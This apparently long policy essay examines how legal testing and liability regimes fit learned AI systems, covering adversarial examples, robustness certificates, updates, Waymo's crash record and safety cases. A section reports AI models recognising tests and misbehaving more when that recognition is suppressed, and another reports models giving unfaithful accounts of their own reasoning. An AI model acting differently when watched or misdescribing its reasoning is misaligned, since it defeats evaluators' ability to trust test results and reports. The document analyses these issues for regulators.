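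Compulsory testing largely removes the advantage of not knowing about a system's failures. Every company covered by the rules must have test results, so a lawyer can no longer advise against producing them, and a competitor that did not test would be breaking the law. The results may still be used as evidence in a lawsuit, but a jury is less likely to hold it against a developer that it has a list of failures if every careful developer has one.

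The rules are much weaker on how hard a company must look for risks. Under the code, companies will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. Failing basic chemistry questions might rule a model out as a chemical weapons risk, but a red team's failure to find a danger in a capable model cannot, because it shows only that what the team tried didn't work. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that providers still decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and need not disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them.

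A company that wants few findings can therefore hire a small team for a short time. The AI Office can run its own evaluations, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

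Compulsory reports may also leave things out. The Knight-Georgetown Institute compared the risk reports that Meta and TikTok must publish under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, with internal documents from American lawsuits. It found a consistent gap between the companies' public safety claims and their own data. One remedy is to use outside testers who can publish without the company's permission. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given six staff of the evaluator METR access to its internal tools and cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

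The AI Office could also ask how many people searched, for how long, with what access, and how many planted flaws they found. A report that ten specialists searched for six weeks and found 18 of 20 planted flaws would still not give a failure rate, but it would let an official distinguish a serious search from a cursory one. An official couldn't do that from the statement "no critical failures found" alone.

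## What legal tests assume about the thing tested

An official who learns that testers found 18 of 20 planted flaws in an AI model will want to draw conclusions about the copies people use next year. Those conclusions depend on assumptions about how the model behaves between tests, over time and from copy to copy. Approval and liability rules also depend on such assumptions, but seldom state them. The assumptions hold for most products, but four of them are often false for learned systems.

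### Similar inputs give similar results

*UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), an international vehicle rule hosted by the United Nations commission UNECE, sets the conditions for approving automatic emergency braking in cars and vans. Testers drive a car towards an obstacle at a few speeds, and the approval also covers the speeds in between. A proposed amendment, the European Commission's *UN R152* (2022), would clarify that testers may choose any speed in the prescribed range. This would make it harder to design a car for the usual test speeds alone, but a few tests are still enough only if the car behaves similarly at similar speeds.

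Brake tests at a few speeds show how a car will stop at the speeds between them, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A car that slows by 7 metres per second every second stops in about 9 metres from 40 kilometres per hour and about 20 metres from 60. Its stopping distance from 50, about 14 metres, can be calculated without another test.

No such formula describes the camera system that decides when to brake. Researchers have known for more than a decade that they can make neural networks fail with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people hardly notice. Given a picture x with the correct label c, the attacker looks for a change δ that alters no colour value by more than a small limit ε but stops the network from labelling x + δ as c. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures of things like cats and trucks, the usual limit is 8/255,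 or about 3% of the full range. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a network that correctly classifies 94.78% of ordinary test pictures and none of them under such an attack.

They also propose an explanation. Each of these pictures consists of 3,072 numbers. By their estimate, real pictures of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways, but the pictures that a typical network confidently labels "cat", many of which look like random noise to people, vary in about 3,060. On this explanation, the "cat" pictures fill so much of the space of possible pictures that a picture of a truck is always close to one of them. Across 18 networks, those whose confidently labeled pictures varied in fewer ways resisted attacks better, which fits the explanation but does not prove it.

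Developers can train a network on adversarial examples to make it more robust. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) correctly classifies about 93.6% of ordinary pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones. The networks in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and a stronger attack might lower the 75.3% figure. The best undefended network correctly classifies about 99.5% of ordinary pictures, so the defended one makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. Still, a manufacturer that has to meet an accuracy threshold has a reason not to defend its camera.

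How much a system's vulnerability to adversarial changes matters depends on who might attack it. An attacker has to calculate such a change carefully, and one is very unlikely to arise by chance on a lawn. Weapons, however, will face enemies who try to attack them this way. Cars are somewhere in between, and attacks on complete products are less reliable than attacks on neural networks tested on their own. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that known attacks always worked against one function of certain commercial systems, but succeeded much less often overall than earlier research suggested. This is probably because many commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected, so an attacker has to do more than fool the camera for a moment.

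### What a robustness certificate covers

To prove something about every input in a region, verification programs usually start with a range for each input value and work out, layer by layer, the range each result must lie in (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*).

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds these two results. Their ranges alone imply only that the sum lies between −4 and 4, but x₂ cancels out, so the sum is 2x₁, which always lies between −2 and 2. A calculation that uses only the ranges therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 3, even though it does. Better methods track how the results depend on each other, or split the input region into pieces and check each one.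 In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the size of the network.

The tools have improved a great deal since *Reluplex* handled networks of 300 neurons in 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 of them. In the main part of the competition, the winner settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers).

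The regions are often tiny, however. One set of problems asks whether a robot will still recognise an object if its camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. For CIFAR-10 pictures with the usual limit of 8/255, one network that researchers had trained to be easy to verify was right about 57% of ordinary pictures, and provably right throughout the region for only 35%. The proofs also depend on the software that produces them. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. (The runner-up, which two researchers had Claude Code write in two months, was not among them.)

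Another approach is to build a network whose output cannot change quickly. If the output's margin above the decision threshold is m, and the output can change by at most K for each unit of change in the input, no change smaller than m/K can alter the decision. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled such networks to two billion parameters, which is still small compared with the leading language models. On ImageNet, their largest network classified 57.0% of the pictures correctly and was provably robust for 41.2% at a distance of 36/255. A version they trained for a distance of 1 classified 41.0% correctly and was provably robust for 22.4%.

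Randomised smoothing works with almost any network, because it requires no knowledge of what happens inside. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and reports the most frequent answer. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would produce that answer, no change shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it, where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Nobody knows p exactly, so the program uses a lower confidence bound. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the mower's camera reports a foot in all 100,000 noisy copies. By the rule of three, p is at least 99.997% with 95% confidence, which gives a distance of about 2.0. With a million copies, all in agreement, the distance would rise only to about 2.3.

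Certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures with up to 100,000 copies of each took more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026). The method still works with large models. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used a 552-million-parameter program to remove the noise before a 305-million-parameter network classified the picture. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy on ImageNet, with 32.7% of pictures certified at a distance of 1.5.

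Distances like these are smaller than they sound. Each is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the colour values. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of √3, or about 1.7, so a certificate for a distance of 2 covers one such pixel but not two, which give a distance of about 2.4. Changing a boot from red to green alters thousands of pixels, so the certificate would not cover it.

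All these certificates support the claim that the output will not change within a stated distance of one input, but they do not show that the output is right. A camera could mistake a particular foot for grass and still be certified to give the same answer for every picture within that distance. The published percentages avoid this problem by counting only pictures with known labels, but they are averages over a sample, so applying them to new pictures assumes that those come from the same mix.

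For a small network with a few physical inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, a proof can establish much of what the braking rule assumes. For a system that relies on camera images, the rule would have to work without that assumption. Testers could choose speeds, obstacles and lighting at random and calculate a confidence bound on the failure rate, but showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, instead of a handful.

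### The version tested is the version used

A laboratory tests a motorcycle helmet for approval by smashing samples of it. The buyer gets a different helmet, so the approval is useful only because the factory can make thousands that are nearly the same. Learned systems start out better in this respect, since every copy of a model contains exactly the same numbers.

The numbers that make up a model often don't stay the same. Developers may round them to fit the model on a cheaper chip, and even the same numbers can produce slightly different results on different machines. The organisers of the verification competition fixed the software version and the hardware for checking counterexamples, because results very close to a decision boundary could otherwise change. Programs that generate text usually choose their words partly at random, so testers have to run the same prompt many times to learn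 what a single version does.

Updates make a bigger difference. Electronic Design's *Testing Maps The Road To Confidence-From-Use* calls the effect of even the simplest software change unpredictable. That is too strong for much ordinary code, because engineers can often see which functions a changed line affects. It is more accurate for retraining, which may change millions of numbers at once and make the mower's camera system fail to detect feet it used to detect.

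Under the December 2025 Geneva text from the GGE on LAWS, states should review any modification that significantly affects how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or the weapon's anticipated effects. Article 36 arguably requires much the same. But testers may have to test the new version thoroughly to find out whether the effect is significant. It would be simpler to treat every retraining as significant until a fixed set of tests shows otherwise.

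Some lawyers propose repeated in-service reviews for weapons that learn in use. But a weapon may change between its last review and the next strike. Armed forces could instead collect data in the field, retrain the model at a base, and deploy the new version only after reviewing it. The weapon would adapt more slowly, but the version in use would be the one reviewed.

In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain its program for detecting collapsed lungs for use with new scanners, and promise to release a new version only if tests show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 93% of collapsed lungs.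 If the new version passes, the company doesn't need to submit a new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for systems that keep learning, if the provider specified the changes at the first assessment.

This approach is sensible for a product that isn't fixed, because the regulator approves a procedure for changing it. But the procedure has to account for repeated attempts. If a company tests twelve monthly versions that all fall just short of the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

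### Products that recognise a test

A product can also behave differently while it is being tested. In September 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during it. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

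Some AI models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of both, and the best models told them apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested, and that it misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing tests.

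Good test results are weaker evidence when a model can recognise tests, although recognition does not prove that it behaves differently in them. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but fails in 1% of all other tasks. Its measured failure rate will be 0.1%, while its failure rate in ordinary use will be 1%. Running more tests that are equally recognisable would make the 0.1% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 1%.

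Volkswagen's engineers wrote their defeat device deliberately, so investigators could find it in the code and prosecutors could charge people. European law defines a defeat device as an element of design. A tendency that a model developed during training fits that definition poorly, because perhaps nobody designed it and no line of code contains it.

Regulators responded to the scandal partly by measuring emissions on the road, which the EU has required for new car types since 2017. The 2022 braking proposal would let testers check that a car does not switch off its emergency braking, or unreasonably change how it brakes, outside the test conditions. For AI models, the nearest equivalent is examining random samples of real use. This protects much better than a laboratory test against models that recognize when they are being tested, but it exposes users' data to inspectors and may reveal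 a dangerous failure only after it has hurt someone.

### Units fail independently

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine. American rules allow suitable airliners to fly up to three hours from an airport if, among other things, their type of engine shuts down in flight no more than about once in 50,000 hours. At that rate, the chance that either engine fails on a ten-hour flight is about one in 2,500. The chance that the other fails during a three-hour diversion is about one in 17,000. If the failures are independent, both happen on about one flight in 42 million.

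Jet engines fail independently enough for this to work, but only because people take care to keep them independent. In 1983 mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. All three stopped over the sea near Miami, and the crew landed safely only after restarting one. The rules for long flights now restrict work on both engines of a twin-engine jet during the same maintenance visit.

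Cars that share a learned system can all make the same mistake. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backwards-facing pickup at an angle across two lanes. A driverless Waymo car misjudged how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. If two human drivers had met the pickup, the first driver's mistake would have been little evidence of what the second would do. Waymo corrected the software and recalled 444 cars.

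A hospital can cope with one mower injury a week more easily than with 50 on the morning of the first frost, even if the yearly total is the same. A shared model is also more attractive to attack, because a trick that works on one copy will probably work on all of them.

Identical copies also have advantages. A factory that makes a million brake discs has to keep testing samples because a few may contain cracks, but a million copies of a model have no manufacturing variation. An accident involving one copy can therefore reveal a flaw that they all share, and a single update can fix it.

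Rules need not assume that units fail independently if they limit how many can fail at once. A manufacturer might send each update to a small part of its fleet first. If a fault shows up once in 1,000 days of mowing, trying the update on 100 mowers for a week gives about a 50% chance of seeing it. The case for gradual release does not depend on whether a system uses machine learning. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. But a gradual release in summer will not reveal a fault that appears only in frost, so critical machines also need a different kind of backup, such as the mower's bumper.

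### Investigators can trace a failure to its cause

In July 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa. A farmer later found the missing part, a titanium disc. It had a fatigue crack that had grown from a manufacturing flaw, and investigators concluded that the airline's inspections had missed the crack. They could then tell the manufacturer what to change and the airline what to look for.

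Liability rules rely on investigations like this when they require a claimant to prove that a defect caused the damage. The December 2025 text on autonomous weapons also relies on them, because it requires states to have effective ways to investigate incidents that may have violated humanitarian law. But when a learned system fails, no part is broken, and the numbers in the model are the same as before the accident.

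Methods for explaining a model's output differ greatly in what claims they can support as evidence. Heat maps, for example, colour the parts of a picture that supposedly most affected a network's output. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the numbers that networks had learned in training with random ones, and found that some methods still produced very similar maps. If a map hardly depends on what the network has learned, it cannot show why the network failed to detect an object such as a boot.

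A language model's own explanation is also weak evidence. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet questions with hints about the answers. When the model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned this only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a court would need evidence about the particular model.

Researchers can also trace the calculations inside a model. When Anthropic's team did this in 2025 for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The tracing is much better evidence of how the model calculated than its own description, but the team got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

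A simple experiment will often be the most useful evidence for a court. If the mower kept its video, an expert can recolour the boot from green to red and run the same camera software again. Suppose the expert does this with 100 videos, and the software recognises 95 of the red boots but only 12 of the green ones. This is strong evidence that the colour made a difference, provided that the editing itself did not affect the results. If only three of the 40,000 training photographs show green boots, the expert can add 500 more, retrain the model and see whether the misses become rarer. If they do, the court would have a cause, a remedy and some grounds for deciding whether a careful manufacturer would have found the problem, without anyone having to explain what each number in the model does.

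The experiment may identify more than one cause. Perhaps the camera would also have recognised the green boot in shorter grass or an hour earlier. Courts are used to this, since most accidents have several causes, but an engineer still has to decide which one to fix.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations help the people who design and troubleshoot military systems much more than the people who use them, and might even make users trust a system too much. This is a good argument against requiring an explanation before every use, but it supports requiring one after an accident, when investigators need to troubleshoot the system.

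Victims can be compensated without a full explanation of what went wrong, and the European presumptions about defects and causation already allow for this. Convicting a person or repairing a model is harder without knowing the cause. A manufacturer that cannot find out why its mower failed to detect a foot can still pay the victim, but only further testing can show that the next version will not make the same mistake.

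## Standards that depend less on prediction

Some standards don't require anyone to predict what a learned system will do in each case. A regulator can ask whether the system causes less harm than the people it replaces, whether its maker can justify calling it safe, and whether someone can stop it quickly if it proves dangerous. Tests and field data come closer to answering these questions than to predicting each case, although all three questions still require some prediction.

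### The careful and competent driver

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The draft statement in the UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) sets the standard above the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

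The draft describes this driver through ten principles, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The government decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions. For some years, British trials will be too small to test whether vehicles meet such a target, and collision figures for a vehicle become available only after the decision to authorise it.

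According to UN News (2026), a United Nations regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, similarly requires cars to match or exceed a competent human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the regulation binds countries that apply it, probably including the EU's members and Japan. A parallel text gives others, such as the United States and China, an optional template. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the competent and careful driver as a "general concept" and lets manufacturers explain how they apply it. Two companies could therefore compare their cars with quite different hypothetical drivers.

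The British government expects vehicles that behave correctly to be as safe, collectively, as careful drivers. But good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of a low crash rate for a machine-learning system than for a person. A driving examiner who sees a learner stop for a pedestrian in a raincoat can assume that the learner would also stop for one in a costume, and nobody can assume this of a machine-learning system.

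*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the behavioural competencies and crash rate of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, using simulations and a test track. The system had only six of 14 competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Either result would be enough to reject it. But the study does not show how often a system with all 14 competencies would crash.

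### Waymo's record

Most of the evidence about actual harm comes from Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on roads other than motorways in the same areas, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. The crash counts for both groups include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

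| Type of crash | Waymo | Average human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

(The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation that treats the human rates as exactly known.)

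These are very large reductions, and an independent study also found fewer crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an overall reduction of 68% in police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles up to 2024. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

The size of the reduction depends partly on how one corrects the data. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of their injury crashes, and raises the human figure accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Driverless cars also have fewer people in them to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that about half of the driverless cars in reported crashes were empty, which explained about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes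 in how often anyone was hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not a car has a passenger, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes.

An average driver is also easier to beat than a careful and competent one. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But given the confidence interval, the data would still show that Waymo was safer unless careful drivers had fewer than about nine serious crashes over this distance, compared with 58 for average drivers. So for serious injuries, Waymo probably meets the British standard on the American streets where it operates.

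Some outcomes are still too rare to support conclusions. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, even though its total is almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed in a test without any deaths. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes with airbag deployments where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that could easily be chance. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes, but average drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time. The figures also exclude motorways and include hardly any driving in snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

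### Is better on average enough?

Driverless cars have fewer crashes than human drivers, and the mix of crashes is also different. Jang found that crashes involving no other vehicle, and crashes while turning across another vehicle's path, each made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human-driven cars, the two numbers were equal.

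Driverless cars have made a few mistakes that hardly any human driver would make. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Almost any human driver would have known she was there.

The injured person's complaint would be that a careful driver would have avoided this particular injury, and the people driverless cars save are mostly not the people they hurt. This is a serious objection to judging a car by its average safety alone, but a poor reason to keep it off the road. Even if all three of Waymo's serious crashes had been of a kind no human would cause, replacing the taxis with average drivers would have prevented those three and caused 58 others.

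The average can help justify allowing a fleet to operate, but it is a weaker excuse for a particular failure. A manufacturer that could have prevented the dragging should still have done so, however good its record. Regulators also need to look at who gets hurt. A fleet could halve total injuries while doubling those among wheelchair users, so the British draft does not allow a disproportionate increase in risk for any group. Waymo's injury crashes were down by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, but the company publishes no figure for wheelchair users. A good average from past years also doesn't rule out a fault that makes thousands of cars fail at once.

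### Comparing a weapon with a soldier

Road comparisons are possible because police record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. Armies have no equivalent of miles driven, because a soldier who sees a farmer with a spade and correctly holds fire leaves no record of that decision. Nobody therefore knows how many correct decisions soldiers make for each mistake.

An army could test soldiers and a weapon on the same recordings and count the errors of both. This might work well for a narrow task, such as telling incoming missiles from airliners on a radar screen. It would work much less well for a street battle, because a soldier watching a recording is not frightened or exhausted, and the people in the recording cannot react.

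A lower error rate could also lead to more attacks. If a weapon makes half as many errors per strike as soldiers do, but the army doubles the number of strikes, the total number of errors stays the same. Such an increase is quite plausible when attacking no longer puts the army's own soldiers at risk. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so they would have to drive more than five times as far as the drivers they replaced before the total number of injury crashes rose.

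If a commander expects an attack with an autonomous weapon to cause excessive civilian deaths, the attack is unlawful even if the average soldier would have killed more people. The comparison with soldiers is more useful for the duty to take precautions, because a commander already has to choose among the available weapons and tactics. Good evidence that an autonomous weapon would harm fewer civilians in a particular attack, without losing any military advantage, is a strong reason to use it.

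### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose the lawnmower's manufacturer claims that the mower will cause no more than one foot injury in a million hours on private lawns. Testing this directly would take about three million hours without an injury. The manufacturer could instead divide the claim into four smaller ones:

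| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A foot comes close to the mower at most once in 100 hours. | Video from a random sample of customers' gardens |
| The camera misses at most 2.3% of these feet. | 200 misses in 10,000 photographs of feet |
| The bumper fails to stop the blades at most once in 1,000 contacts. | 3,000 contacts on a test rig without a failure |
| The bumper is no more likely to fail when the camera has missed the foot. | Wiring diagrams showing that the bumper cuts the power without using the camera's software |

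The argument connecting them is that an injury requires a foot to come close, the camera to miss it and the bumper to fail. The injury rate is therefore at most

1/100 × 0.023 × 1/1,000 = 0.00000023 per hour,

or about one in 4.3 million hours. If the first three figures are each 95% confidence bounds, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is no more than 15%, so the manufacturer can have at least 85% confidence in the result, provided the fourth claim is true.

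No amount of testing with photographs could have supported this figure, because the camera misses too many feet. The safety case also relies on the bumper, whose wiring engineers can inspect. It makes the weakest point easier to find, which is that wet leaves might both hide a boot from the camera and jam the bumper. If a third of the camera's misses happen on wet leaves, and the bumper fails there once in 50 contacts, the injury rate rises to about one in 590,000 hours and the main claim is false. A reviewer who notices this can ask for a few thousand bumper tests on wet leaves.

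Kapusta and colleagues give another reason to put all the evidence into one argument. If a security team checks a robot's software and a safety board checks its mechanical parts, both may fail to test whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously.

Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, following a 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. The new UN regulation on automated driving also requires them. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the regulation relies more on safety cases, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The approval authority reviews the safety case and checks whether the manufacturer has considered the reasonably foreseeable situations.

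### When the author wants a particular answer

The company that writes a safety case wants to sell the product, so it has a reason to collect favourable evidence and leave out the rest. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards open, and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. The safety case should have identified the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe, but it made people more confident in the aircraft.

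A company can be selective with test results too, since it can choose the photographs and the threshold. Unlike a score of 98%, a safety case at least shows outsiders which assumptions matter, but this helps only if an outsider examines it. The reviewer should be independent of the company, see the failed tests as well as the successful ones, and be tasked with trying to disprove the main claim. For the mower, the reviewer would look for conditions in which the camera and the bumper fail together.

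A weakness of the UN system is that countries applying the regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer may be able to take its safety case to the least demanding authority. Kapusta and colleagues' proposed framework for the American military has a different weakness, because it leaves developers to set the criteria by which others will judge their systems and does not prescribe an acceptable level of performance or risk.

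A safety case also contains claims that people can check later. If feet come close to customers' mowers once every ten hours instead of once every 100, the manufacturer's argument no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

### Learning from use

Suppose the manufacturer sells 10,000 mowers, and each runs for ten hours a week. After one week without an injury, the 95% upper confidence bound on the injury rate is about one per 33,000 hours. After 30 weeks without an injury, it is one per million hours. These data come from the gardens where customers use the mower, so the manufacturer doesn't have to guess how those gardens differ from a test set, though next year's gardens may be different.

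Waymo's record shows the same process on a larger scale. After 56.7 million miles, its estimated reduction in serious crashes was 85%, but there had been so few crashes that the true figure could have been anywhere from under 50% to nearly 100%. The range is now 85% to 99%.

However, Waymo's total combines many software versions. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. If a new version drove that far without a serious crash, Waymo could say with 95% confidence that that version's serious-crash rate was below 0.06 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. But the rate for all versions combined is about 0.01. A new version five times as dangerous as its predecessors would have about a 6% chance of no serious crashes over that distance. Field data can therefore show fairly quickly that an update is safer than human drivers, but take much longer to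 show that it is no worse than the version it replaced.

Monitoring protects people only if somebody acts on the results, and the rule for when to act is best set before they come in. The mower's manufacturer might agree to withdraw the product if it injures three people in the first million hours. A mower that meets the limit of one injury in a million hours has an 8% chance of being withdrawn unnecessarily. A mower ten times as dangerous will almost certainly be withdrawn, after about three weeks on average. A larger fleet would reveal the problem sooner, but three people would still be injured before the withdrawal.

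### Reports, recalls and missing miles

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report their crashes, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required this nationally since 2021. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety points out that companies do not have to report how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and the others do not, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. Regulators could easily fix this, and probably should before the fleets grow much larger.

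The crash reports are also hard to use. For driverless trips, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a researcher who counts only "None" as driverless gets 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's.

The UN regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their cars in use and report significant safety events. In Britain, the transport secretary must publish an annual report on the performance of self-driving vehicles, and the government can demand data and impose sanctions. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died.

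All of these duties depend on honest reports. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the accident in San Francisco, saying the company had not shown officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise later admitted sending NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging. It also recalled 950 cars to change their software.

### Harm that a recall cannot undo

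Monitoring a product after release tests its safety on the public. This is easier to defend when the harm is small, or when the product replaces something more dangerous. If a delivery robot bumps into people's ankles, the company will get many reports within days and can slow the robots down. Driverless taxis replace human drivers, who also kill people, and those deaths continue during any wait for perfect evidence.

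A standard that relies on reports of failures is much harder to defend for rare disasters. Suppose 100 chemical plants use the same learned controller, which releases toxic gas on average once per 1,000 years of operation at each plant. There is about a 90% chance that nothing will happen in the first year, and the first report of the fault may be of a release that kills several hundred people. Near misses can give an earlier warning if they have the same causes as the disaster. For example, an engineer might notice that the controller often lets the pressure rise too far. But if the fault causes no smaller failures first, there will be no such warning.

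A company must also still be able to reach the product it wants to recall. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but not copies that other people have already downloaded. An attacker who discovers how to fool every car in a fleet may wait and use the method on all of them at once, so that no earlier incident prompts a recall.

An army can withdraw a weapon after a wrong strike, which may prevent another, but only after people have been killed. It can reduce this risk by first letting the weapon select targets for several months while people make every decision to fire. Analysts could then compare its selections with what they know about the targets and find mistakes before anyone is killed. However, the enemy would not yet have had a reason to learn how to deceive the weapon.
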